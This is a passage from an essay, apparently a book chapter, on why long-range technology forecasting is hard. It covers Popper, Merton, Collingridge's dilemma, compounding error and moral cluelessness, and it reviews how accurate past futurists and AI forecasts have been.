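Accelerationists and their critics both depend on forecasts, because weighing a danger requires some idea of how likely it is. Some forecasts fail because the forecaster was careless or lacked data. Other developments may be impossible to predict, however careful the forecaster, and several philosophers and social scientists have argued that this is true of much of technology's future. Unlike Vinge's argument, theirs would apply even if nobody ever built a mind smarter than ours.

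### Predicting a discovery

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the shortest of these arguments in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief that people can predict the course of history, as Marx thought he had done. The economics site Mises Wire gives the argument in three steps:

- The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
- Nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow.
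- So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Anyone who could predict everything about a discovery would already have made it. Suppose a physicist in 1890 had predicted that Einstein would publish special relativity in 1905, and had described the theory in full. She would then have known the theory in 1890, so she would have discovered it before Einstein did.

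This is a good argument about the content of discoveries, but people can often foresee that a problem will be solved even if they don't yet know how. The biologists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 expected it to take fifteen years. They finished in 2003, partly with machines that nobody had built when they started.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) offers a general version of this idea, the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines where the piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills up. He admits that the conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might be too difficult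 to develop even with endless effort, or people might keep doing research for ever and still never develop it.

The reply to Popper works only for problems that someone has already thought of. In 1890 nobody could have forecast that physicists would learn to release energy from the atomic nucleus, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. The same is true of dangers. Bostrom observes that people thought of many of the gravest existential risks only in recent decades, and infers that there are probably more to discover. So we can reasonably expect surprises even though we can't say what they will be.

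Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it. In a passage that the blogger naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepted that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments "will take place under certain conditions". New knowledge has little influence in a village where everyone farms as their grandparents did. The faster knowledge grows, the more of people's lives will depend on things that nobody has discovered yet, so acceleration makes Popper's argument apply to more of the future.

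### Why actions have effects that nobody expected

Technology can also surprise people when they make no new discoveries. In a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why people who act for a purpose so often get results they did not expect. He found five reasons:

- They don't know enough, and finding out more would take time and effort that they need for other things.
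- They make mistakes, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- They want the immediate result so badly that they don't think about any others.
- Their values require the act, so they don't consider what else it will lead to.
- Someone predicts in public what will happen, and people change their behaviour because of the prediction.

Most of these obstacles to foresight are not limits in principle. A planner can correct for habit and impatience, and someone who acts from duty could often foresee the consequences if she tried. Ignorance persists partly because learning more takes time and effort. An engineer could spend another year studying a bridge, but if she tried to trace every effect it might have, she would never build it.

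The last reason, that a prediction can change what it predicts, is different because more care by the forecaster may not help. Merton's example was Marx's prediction that wealth would become more and more concentrated while the masses grew poorer. The prediction encouraged workers to organise, and their unions helped slow the process Marx had predicted. Schummer and Baird (2004) describe a similar complaint about forecasts of nanotechnology by Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum, who argued that ordinary forecasting ignores that the people predicting this future are also making it. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in ten years may attract investors who make it come true, or alarm governments into preventing it.

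Forecasters can sometimes allow for the way people react to a forecast. Suppose a radio station announces each morning that *p* per cent of drivers will use a certain bridge, and drivers respond by avoiding it, so that the actual figure is 80 − 0.6*p* per cent. If the station announces 70, only 38 per cent use the bridge. If it announces 50, the actual figure is also 50, and the forecast is correct even though everyone has heard it. But the station has to know how drivers react. It can learn this by watching them every morning, whereas nobody has a record of how people react to a technology that does not exist yet.

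### Too early or too late

One response is to wait and see what a technology does, then change it if necessary. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that this usually fails as well. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

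*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates this as a formal dilemma. People can try to control a technology either by predicting its effects early or by reacting to them as they appear. Control fails either way, because early predictions are unreliable and the technology has become rigid by the time its effects appear.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but he thought nobody could have predicted that cars would cause air pollution and other harms. Now people can see the harms, but they have built suburbs, supermarkets and industries on the assumption that most adults can drive. Changing an established technology means also changing the many others that have come to depend on it.

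Acceleration makes this worse if harm takes a fixed time to appear. Suppose a new device has 1,000 users and a harmful effect that shows up after five years. If the number of users doubles every year, it will reach 32,000 by the time the harm appears. If it doubles every six months, it will reach about a million, and far more people and companies will depend on the device.

Both halves of the dilemma are overstated. People usually know something about a new technology's effects at the start. Croy points out that people could forecast the effects of the electric car, a new technology in 1990, much better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, some doctors foresaw that it would poison people and warned against it, but the companies sold it for decades anyway. Established technologies can also be changed, since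 governments eventually got the lead out of petrol without getting rid of cars.

Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, give the example of using many small production units, which leave more options open than a few very large ones. Collingridge thought that people could judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system itself, without knowing what would happen to it.

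Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some forecast of how frequent and how serious mistakes will be. He also denies that a flexible choice leaves more options open in general, since every decision closes some and opens others. People need to keep the desirable options, so they have to predict which ones those will be. Croy argues that if they knew nothing, they would have no more reason to choose a correctable technology than any other and might as well choose at random.

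Croy is right about the price, but Collingridge can keep part of his claim. Genus and Stirling note that, in Collingridge's view, people may know enough about a class of similar decisions to avoid big mistakes, even if they know little about the particular technology. A town council that has seen three large incinerators run over budget has a reason to prefer small ones, although it cannot say what would go wrong with a fourth. This reasoning still relies on a rough prediction.

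### Small errors over long periods

Even a forecaster who understands a process quite well can end up far out if the process compounds. Suppose that an economy will grow by either 2 or 3 per cent a year, and that she doesn't know which. Starting from a size of 1, the economy will reach these sizes:

| Years | At 2% a year | At 3% a year | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.10 |
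| 50 | 2.69 | 4.38 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 19.22 | 2.65 |
| 200 | 52.5 | 369 | 7.0 |

After ten years she will be wrong by about 10 per cent at most, which is good enough for many purposes. After a hundred years, the higher answer is about 2.7 times the lower. The ratio between them after *t* years is (1.03/1.02)^*t*, which grows exponentially and doubles about every 71 years.

A difference of one percentage point in annual growth can greatly change a long-range economic forecast. In 2007, Bostrom calculated that the world economy would be almost 50 times larger by 2100 if it kept growing as it had over the previous half-century. That requires growth of about 4.3 per cent a year. At 3.3 per cent, the economy would be only about 20 times larger.

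In some systems the error doubles much faster. If it doubles every two days, as it might in a model of the weather, forecasting twenty days further ahead requires measuring the starting conditions about a thousand times more precisely, because the error doubles ten times in twenty days. Better instruments still help, but each improvement extends the forecast only slightly.

Compounding reduces the accuracy of some kinds of forecast more than others. In the example with the two growth rates, the forecaster can be sure that the economy will grow, whichever rate is correct. She can also say roughly when it will be ten times its present size, since that takes about 78 years at 3 per cent and 116 years at 2 per cent. These times differ by a factor of only about one and a half, as they would for any other target size, whereas the two estimates of the economy's size in 200 years differ by a factor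 of seven.

Errors can also shrink over time. If a pond has enough food for 1,000 fish, it will probably contain about 1,000 fish in ten years, whether someone puts in 50 or 100 today. Compounding errors are a problem when growth feeds on itself and nothing limits it, which is what believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

### When nobody can tell which act is better

A forecaster might get the next fifty years right and still not know whether an act was good on the whole, because its effects continue after that. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that this is the normal situation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* give his premises:

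- Acts that affect who will be born usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
- Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and so are many of the causes of such acts, including some that seem trivial.
- The consequences that anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

If a driver stops to let a pedestrian cross, he may get home a minute later. If he and his wife conceive a child that night, it will probably be a different child, and in a few centuries there may be thousands of people who would otherwise not have existed. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

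Lenman used the argument against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. He thought this view cannot guide people if they have no idea what most of the consequences are. But the difficulty also arises for people who aren't consequentialists. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, starts from the idea that consequences should guide decisions at least in part, which most people accept.

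Greaves thinks that cases like the doctor's are "simple" and harmless. The doctor had no reason to think that saving the woman was more likely to lead to a tyrant than letting her die. For each story in which saving her ends badly, there is another, equally likely as far as he can tell, in which letting her die ends just as badly. So the unforeseeable effects cancel out in his estimate, though not in reality. Suppose that saving her has a foreseeable value of +1, and that the hidden effects are equally likely to add 1,000 or subtract 1,000. The expected value is

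0.5 × 1,001 + 0.5 × (−999) = 1,

which is just the foreseeable part. The chance that saving her turns out well is still only a half, but he has a reason to save her and no reason not to.

Lenman distrusted this step because it treats possibilities as equally likely when nobody has a reason to favour one, and the result can depend on how they are listed. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and all lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides of 1 centimetre or less. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely instead, only an eighth do. Greaves thinks such reasoning causes much less trouble than Lenman supposed, and it does seem safe in the doctor's case, where the two lists of possibilities are mirror images. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares Lenman's title, replies more simply that saving a child's life has an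 expected value of one life saved, and that not knowing the distant future is no reason against it.

The "complex" cases are harder because people have specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no good way to weigh them against each other. For example, handing out mosquito nets saves children's lives. It may also change the size of a country's population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good for later generations and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume they cancel out.

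Speeding up technology is mostly a complex case. Faster research could bring cures sooner and provide defences before the next natural plague. It could also produce weapons sooner and leave people less time to notice their mistakes. None of these effects is equally likely under slower research. *Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007) adds that such revolutions can reshape culture and perhaps human nature, so it may be unclear even whose standards to judge the result by.

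Suppose that going faster has a foreseeable benefit of +10, and that its long-run effects are worth either +1,000 or −1,000. If *p* is the probability that they are good, the expected value is

10 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 10 + 1,000(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is exactly 0.5, the answer is 10, and people should go faster. But if the evidence allows any value of *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, the answer could be anywhere from −190 to +210. Doubling the foreseeable benefit only shifts the range to −180 to +220. In the doctor's case, even a small foreseeable benefit was decisive because the long-run effects dropped out of the sum.

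Some people deny that anyone should have such a vague probability. In a forum discussion, *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, one participant argued that a rational person should give a single number, and that similar reasoning would also make people clueless about their own interests. The formula does give an answer with a single number, but the answer here changes sign at *p* = 0.495, and it is hard to see how anybody could show that the true figure is 0.51 and not 0.48. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, by contrast rejects Greaves's division into simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

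The division between simple and complex cases may well be a matter of degree, but it is still useful for judging arguments about acceleration. An accelerationist who argues that the visible benefits should decide because the distant effects are unknown is treating a complex case as a simple one. A critic who argues the same way from the visible harms is doing so too. The case for or against a particular technology can be much clearer than the case for or against speed in general. For example, there are far stronger reasons to expect good from a malaria vaccine than from a method for making viruses more contagious.

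### What people can still foresee

These arguments still allow several kinds of forecast. Michael Nielsen had already used physics to rule out some futures, such as one in which people send messages faster than light. Physics can also show that something is possible long before anyone can build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation relating a rocket's speed to the fuel it burns, and used it to argue that rockets could leave the Earth. The first satellite went into orbit 54 years later.

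Researchers use known physical laws and computer simulations to study machines that nobody can make yet. Bostrom, following Drexler, calls this "theoretical applied science". If the Technological Completion Conjecture is true and research continues, people will eventually be able to do whatever these studies correctly show to be possible. We still don't know whether they will choose to, or what will happen if they do. Bostrom thinks this may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and customs, and on chance. Acceleration can affect all of these, so knowing which capabilities people will eventually have is not enough to judge whether hurrying towards them is wise.

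People can also make conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if something else does. Bostrom mentions that someone who always had a 20-year-old's risk of dying would live for about a thousand years on average. If the risk is one in a thousand every year, the average wait until death is a thousand years. This calculation is sound whether or not anybody finds a way to stop ageing.

Conditional forecasts can cover social effects too. In *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, a paper for an American government workshop in 2000, Crow and Sarewitz considered how cheap, very sensitive medical sensors would affect insurance. Insurers can cover everyone at a moderate price because they don't know who will fall ill. Suppose that 10 people in every 100 will need treatment costing £50,000. If nobody knows which 10, everyone can be covered for £5,000 each. If a test identifies them,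 insurers will want to charge those 10 people the full £50,000 or refuse them, and the other 90 will look for a cheaper policy. One can predict this pressure without knowing how the sensors work or who will invent them, though whether insurers act on it depends on the law.

The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom's example is a traveller who could be almost anywhere one hour into her journey but will be at her destination after five. He sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, endless cycles of collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above present technology, and a posthuman condition. He argues that the longer the period, the less likely the cycles are to continue through it. If each cycle has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, because people either die out or break through to something new, the chance that the pattern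 continues for 100 cycles is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

Bostrom notes, however, that the cycles could go on for ever if the chance of escape falls quickly enough. If it starts at 5 per cent and halves with each cycle, for example, the chance that they never end is about 90 per cent. A plateau could also last if a very stable government used surveillance to prevent change. Otherwise, he expects civilisation to leave its present narrow range sooner or later. This is a real forecast, but it leaves open whether humanity will become extinct or posthuman, which is what both sides of the argument about acceleration want to know.

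### Can people prepare without predicting?

Crow and Sarewitz thought officials were using the limits of prediction as an excuse for not examining how the research they funded would affect society. The officials assumed the effects would all be good, and one of their reasons for not looking further was that nobody can prepare for a future nobody can predict. Crow and Sarewitz called this reason "irrelevant", because preparation "obviously does not require accurate prediction". People need knowledge to act on, the ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions that can adapt in time. Their example was nineteenth-century England, where the government had no effective policies for the rapid move from farms to factories, and the result was the squalor Dickens described.

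Bostrom quotes this passage as an example of the extreme view that people can do without prediction. He replies that everything on the list depends on it. Experience is useful only if the future will resemble the past in the right ways. Close attention to the present helps only if it gives some indication of what will happen next, and nobody can design an adaptable institution without some idea of what it will have to adapt to. He adds that, strictly speaking, every decision requires a prediction. For example, people lift a glass to drink because they predict that drinking will quench their thirst.

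Bostrom is right, and his reply is much the same as Croy's objection to Collingridge. But his reply is a little unfair to Crow and Sarewitz, who said only that people can do without *accurate* prediction. They made rough predictions themselves. For example, they extended current trends in military robotics and asked whether soldiers might become safer than civilians in wartime. They also wanted researchers to study how societies had responded to earlier technologies, so that governments could anticipate the likely course of social change.

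The remaining dispute is about how far the ability to respond can replace foresight. A fire brigade doesn't need to know which house will burn next, but it does rely on forecasts that only a few houses will burn at once and that most fires will spread slowly enough for an engine to arrive. The kind of institutions Crow and Sarewitz wanted could deal with unemployment or an unfair insurance market in this way, because people would have time to see the problem and try different solutions. Bostrom worries that there may also be traps that people can avoid only if they see them in advance. If a new technology could destroy the institutions that are supposed to respond to it, somebody has to predict that before people use it, even if the prediction is poor.

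## How accurate have long-range forecasts of technology been?

Many technology forecasts from the second half of the twentieth century can now be checked, and several people have counted how many were right. Their results range from over 90 per cent correct to under 10 per cent, sometimes for the same forecaster.

### Dates for superhuman machines

Researchers were making hopeful predictions about AI before I. J. Good wrote about it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The conference's organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

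Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, but this is only weak evidence that he was a poor forecaster. "More likely than not" could mean a probability of 55 per cent, and someone who gives that figure expects to be wrong nearly half the time. We would need many such forecasts from Good to judge his skill.

Vinge's range was 2005 to 2030. The lower limit held, and nobody can check the upper one until the end of 2030. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes a second forecast he made in 1993, that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence".

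Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, but it is still unclear whether his forecast came true. If somebody builds a superhuman machine in 2029, an admirer of Vinge could say that the computers of 2023 were already powerful enough and that programmers only had to find out how to use them. A critic could reply that not knowing how to do something is the same as lacking the means. Although the forecast has a clear date, it doesn't specify how to judge whether it came true, and most of the other forecasts on record have the same problem.

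### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil is a much better subject for study because he wrote down many predictions and dated them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world he expected in 2009 and 2019.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's description of 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Of the grades given by the nine people who answered his appeal, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A separate group from the volunteering website Youtopia was harsher, with 30 per cent of grades true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

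Kurzweil had also graded himself. By his own count, he was right about 102 of 108 predictions (94 per cent) in one assessment and 127 of 147 (86 per cent) in another. He used different lists, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own forecasts.

In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12 per cent of the grades were "true", 12 per cent "weakly true", 15 per cent "weakly false" and 52 per cent "false". The share of favourable grades was 24 per cent for these twenty-year forecasts, compared with 42 per cent for the ten-year ones. Some of that difference may be due to the different volunteers.

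The volunteers agreed completely about only five statements, all of which they considered false. These were about virtual reality, such as phone calls in which three-dimensional images would make the other person seem to be in the room. The statement with the best average grade was that a human underclass would still exist. The next best, which was far from obvious in 1999, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption to protect their privacy, while databases recorded practically everything they did.

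One reader commented on Armstrong's results that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better with software. Kurzweil expected computers made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but the industry still uses silicon. He correctly expected reliable speech recognition, translation during ordinary conversation and wide use of neural networks. The reader thought that nobody would have predicted these by extending the trends in the language programs of 1999, and that several had come true only a few years before 2020.

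Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing show how a trend can mislead. In 2001, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year, so people's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged. He had rounded up the actual increase, which was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and then assumed that it would accelerate. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up as they reduced early deaths, which is little evidence of whether medicine can stop ageing.

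Some of his readers think he is right about what will happen but too early. His description of 2019 should then fit 2029 if everything arrives ten years late, or 2039 if progress takes twice as long as he thought. A better score in those years would not prove either theory. Most of his statements stay true once they become true, so almost any list of possible inventions will score better if the graders wait long enough.

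### Earlier lists

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned professional futurist, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts with scientific and industrial backgrounds to grade the forecasts. Each expert graded every forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for an absurdity, and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). By that standard, about 45 per cent of the forecasts were accurate.

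The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

Muehlhauser was more worried about Kahn and Wiener's confidence than about their hit rate. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. That statement is ambiguous, but the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". At most, that means odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of about 83 per cent. If every innovation on the first list was more likely than even the best bets on the second, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83 per cent. Kahn and Wiener should therefore have expected at least 83 successes, but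 they got about 45.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) wanted to test people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a small research firm, collected about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions in it. Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 23 right and 29 wrong, Clarke got 129 right and 148 wrong, and Heinlein got 19 right and 41 wrong.

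Asimov made some impressive predictions in 1964. He wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, although people would be planning a manned expedition, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. But he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to increasingly float a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got one right and sixteen wrong among the predictions that Arb considered difficult. Several of his successes were safe bets, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time.

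Karnofsky called the three writers mediocre as a group but not hopeless. He noticed that people often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting long-range predictions right, and look foolish mainly because they claim to be sure. The numbers support this if one accepts the grades given to the predictions.

### Why the graders disagree

A much harsher count grades each prediction exactly as written, with no credit for near misses. By this method, 7 per cent of the predictions on a list of Kurzweil's that Wikipedia once carried were correct, compared with 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for the futurist Patrick Dixon. The 7 and 86 per cent figures are both for Kurzweil, so most of the difference between them must come from the choice of predictions and the rules for grading them.

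Karnofsky's percentages leave out the predictions that Arb classed as ambiguous or near misses. If these count as failures, Asimov's score falls from 44 to 35 per cent, Clarke's from 47 to 40, and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. That is probably too strict on the ambiguous predictions, which may not be wrong, but near misses should count as failures. Arb was also generous in places. For example, it marked as right a passage in which the writer only asks questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

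Other grades look too severe. In 1949, Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, but Arb marked the prediction as wrong. A reader of Karnofsky's article cited this as an example of how debatable the grades were. Whether Heinlein was right depends on whether "space travel" means a few astronauts in orbit or ordinary passengers travelling to the Moon.

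Vague wording can make it hard to judge whether a forecast came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true early if wide access means thousands of users, but long after 1991 if it means billions. Even forecasts that look exact can be unclear. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which was about right for new cars, but the average for all cars on the road was about 22.

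A forecaster's score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of 50 per cent. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction would give it zero. Some predictions depend on others. If a forecaster expects nanotube computers and draws three further conclusions from them, one mistake may count as four.

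Measured accuracy also depends on how the grades are counted. The figure of 12 per cent "true" for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions is the share of all the grades that volunteers gave, not the share of predictions that came true. When the grades for each prediction are averaged and rounded to the nearest point on the scale, only 3 of the 105 predictions come out as true and 32 as false. The rest fall in between, often because the graders disagreed.

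The graders may also be mistaken about the present. Volunteers may not know a device already exists, and Kurzweil may think it is far more common than it is. One reader suspected that Kurzweil called a technology "common" when it was merely for sale.

Even if everyone agreed on the grades, they would still have to decide what counts as a good result. Armstrong wrote that 30 per cent is much better than chance, because the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions, but nobody has worked out what score chance would produce on such a list. A forecaster can get every prediction right by choosing easy ones, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years' time and that wars will continue. Karnofsky mentions two other studies with success rates of 76 and 37 per cent, but says these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.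 A fair test would compare Kurzweil's predictions with the answers other well-informed people gave to the same questions in 1999, but nobody collected such answers.

Muehlhauser looked for studies that avoid these problems and commissioned a new one, but learned little from any of them. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and even the organisers of the most famous projects had apparently never checked the results. He also pointed out that an ideal test of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years.

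The record shows that confident long-range forecasters have been far too confident. This conclusion is more certain than any single accuracy percentage, because Kahn and Wiener's predictions would fall well short of their own expectations even if the graders were wrong about a quarter of the list. The record also suggests that informed people can make some surprising predictions that come true decades later, but we can't use it to estimate how often a particular forecaster today will do so.

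### Can forecasts about AI be better?

Karnofsky studied the science-fiction writers to learn how seriously to take forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought these forecasts deserved more trust than Asimov's. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had mostly guessed, whereas the newer forecasters had surveyed hundreds of AI researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports, stated probabilities and practised judging their own confidence. He argued that people should pay attention to the new forecasts even if they were only as good as the old ones.

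The second argument is sound. If a weather forecaster who is right half the time predicts a hurricane, people should at least find out where the shelters are. The first argument is weaker, because extra work improves a forecast only if it addresses the uncertain part.

Bio Anchors, one of the reports behind Karnofsky's view, illustrates the difficulty of long-range forecasting. It uses comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. It puts the probability of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100.

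The model's probability for 2100 depends heavily on how much cheaper computation becomes after 2025. It is 34 per cent if the price does not fall at all and 88 per cent if computation becomes free. The forecaster has to predict that price decades ahead, and many futurists got this kind of prediction wrong around 2000, when they assumed that computers would keep improving at the same speed in every respect. The model is still useful because it shows which question matters most, but a precise probability can make people forget that it is based on a rough estimate.

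Another way to improve forecasts is to have people with different strengths debate them. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The two groups spent four months discussing short-term and long-term threats to humanity, with rewards for sharing their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-term threat from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

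The superforecasters have a track record, but Muehlhauser notes that most of the questions in the Good Judgment Project, the best-known study of such people, looked only one to six months ahead. Someone who is very good at predicting whether a government will fall by the summer may not be good at predicting the year 2100. The specialists know more about the machines, but people who worry about a danger are more likely to specialise in it. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, and past forecasts are not enough to settle the disagreement between the two groups.

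### What technology can do and what it does to people

*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its author's impressions from reading many old predictions, suggests that futurists have mostly been good at predicting what technology would eventually be able to do, provided that they respected the laws of physics. It also suggests that they were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to foresee long-term effects on society. Educated opinion in general, by its account, greatly underestimated what technology would make possible.

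Arb's grades make it possible to test part of this, because Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for the purely technological ones, so the remainder follows by subtraction:

| Writer | What technology can do | Its interaction with economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
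| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |
| Together | 110 of 216 right (51%) | 61 of 173 right (35%) |

All three writers did better on technology. The difference between 51 and 35 per cent is only a rough guide, because the figures leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, and most of the predictions are Clarke's. The predictions about technology may also have been easier. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence available, and it is consistent with the forum post.

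Remote work shows that a forecast of what technology will make possible can be right while a forecast of how people will use it is wrong. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to take place at a distance by 2019. The technology existed by then, but most people preferred to meet in person. In 2020 a pandemic kept them at home, and both predictions came true for a while. Nobody could have predicted this from the technology alone. Similarly, Clarke wrote in 1964 that people would be able to do business from Bali as easily as from London. He was right about what would be possible, but most companies kept offices in London.

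Predictions of harm have been no more accurate than predictions of benefit. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. When this did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Much like the enthusiasts, he extended one trend and underestimated how people would respond to it. So critics of acceleration cannot use the failures of futurists as evidence for their own forecasts of disaster.

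People have predicted some social facts accurately long in advance. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Many of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, which makes the forecast's accuracy less surprising.

The best-designed evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for probabilities and recorded their answers. His earlier results led to the common claim that experts' political forecasts are hardly better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy fell towards chance by less than he had assumed, and that few of those forecasts looked more than five years ahead.

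Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose forecasts of slow changes, namely which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, praises it for assessing the forecasts systematically instead of singling out a very good or bad one.

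The share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of skill when the event is rare. If 4 countries out of 100 acquire nuclear weapons, someone who predicts that none will is right about 96 of them without knowing anything about any country. One alternative is to pair each country that acquired the weapons with each one that did not. The score is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the country that acquired them the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

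*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that, on this measure, specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons even when forecasting 25 years ahead, and generalists scored 0.89. Borders were harder to forecast, with a best score of 0.86 over five years, and specialists did no better than generalists. The paper suggests that most of the questions were fairly easy and that the forecasters may also have been unusually talented.

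These scores are excellent, but they measure how well forecasters ranked the countries. A forecaster who gave one country a 2 per cent chance of building a bomb and every other country 1 per cent would get a perfect score if only the first country built one, even though she had thought it very unlikely. Building a bomb also takes years and usually leaves traces, such as reactors and enrichment plants, that a specialist can see long before the first test.

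This limits what we can learn from the study about acceleration. It shows that experts can sometimes forecast accurately 25 years ahead when the subject changes slowly, but accelerationists want more things to change quickly. None of these studies separately counted forecasts of whether a technology would leave people better off overall.

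## Does an unknown outcome give a reason to go faster, to go slower or to wait?

Imagine a passenger on a train without windows. She can make it go faster or slower, but she doesn't know whether it is heading for the seaside or a broken bridge. If she thinks both are equally likely, and one would be as good as the other would be bad, the two possibilities cancel out, like the hidden effects in the doctor's case, and give her no reason to speed up or slow down.

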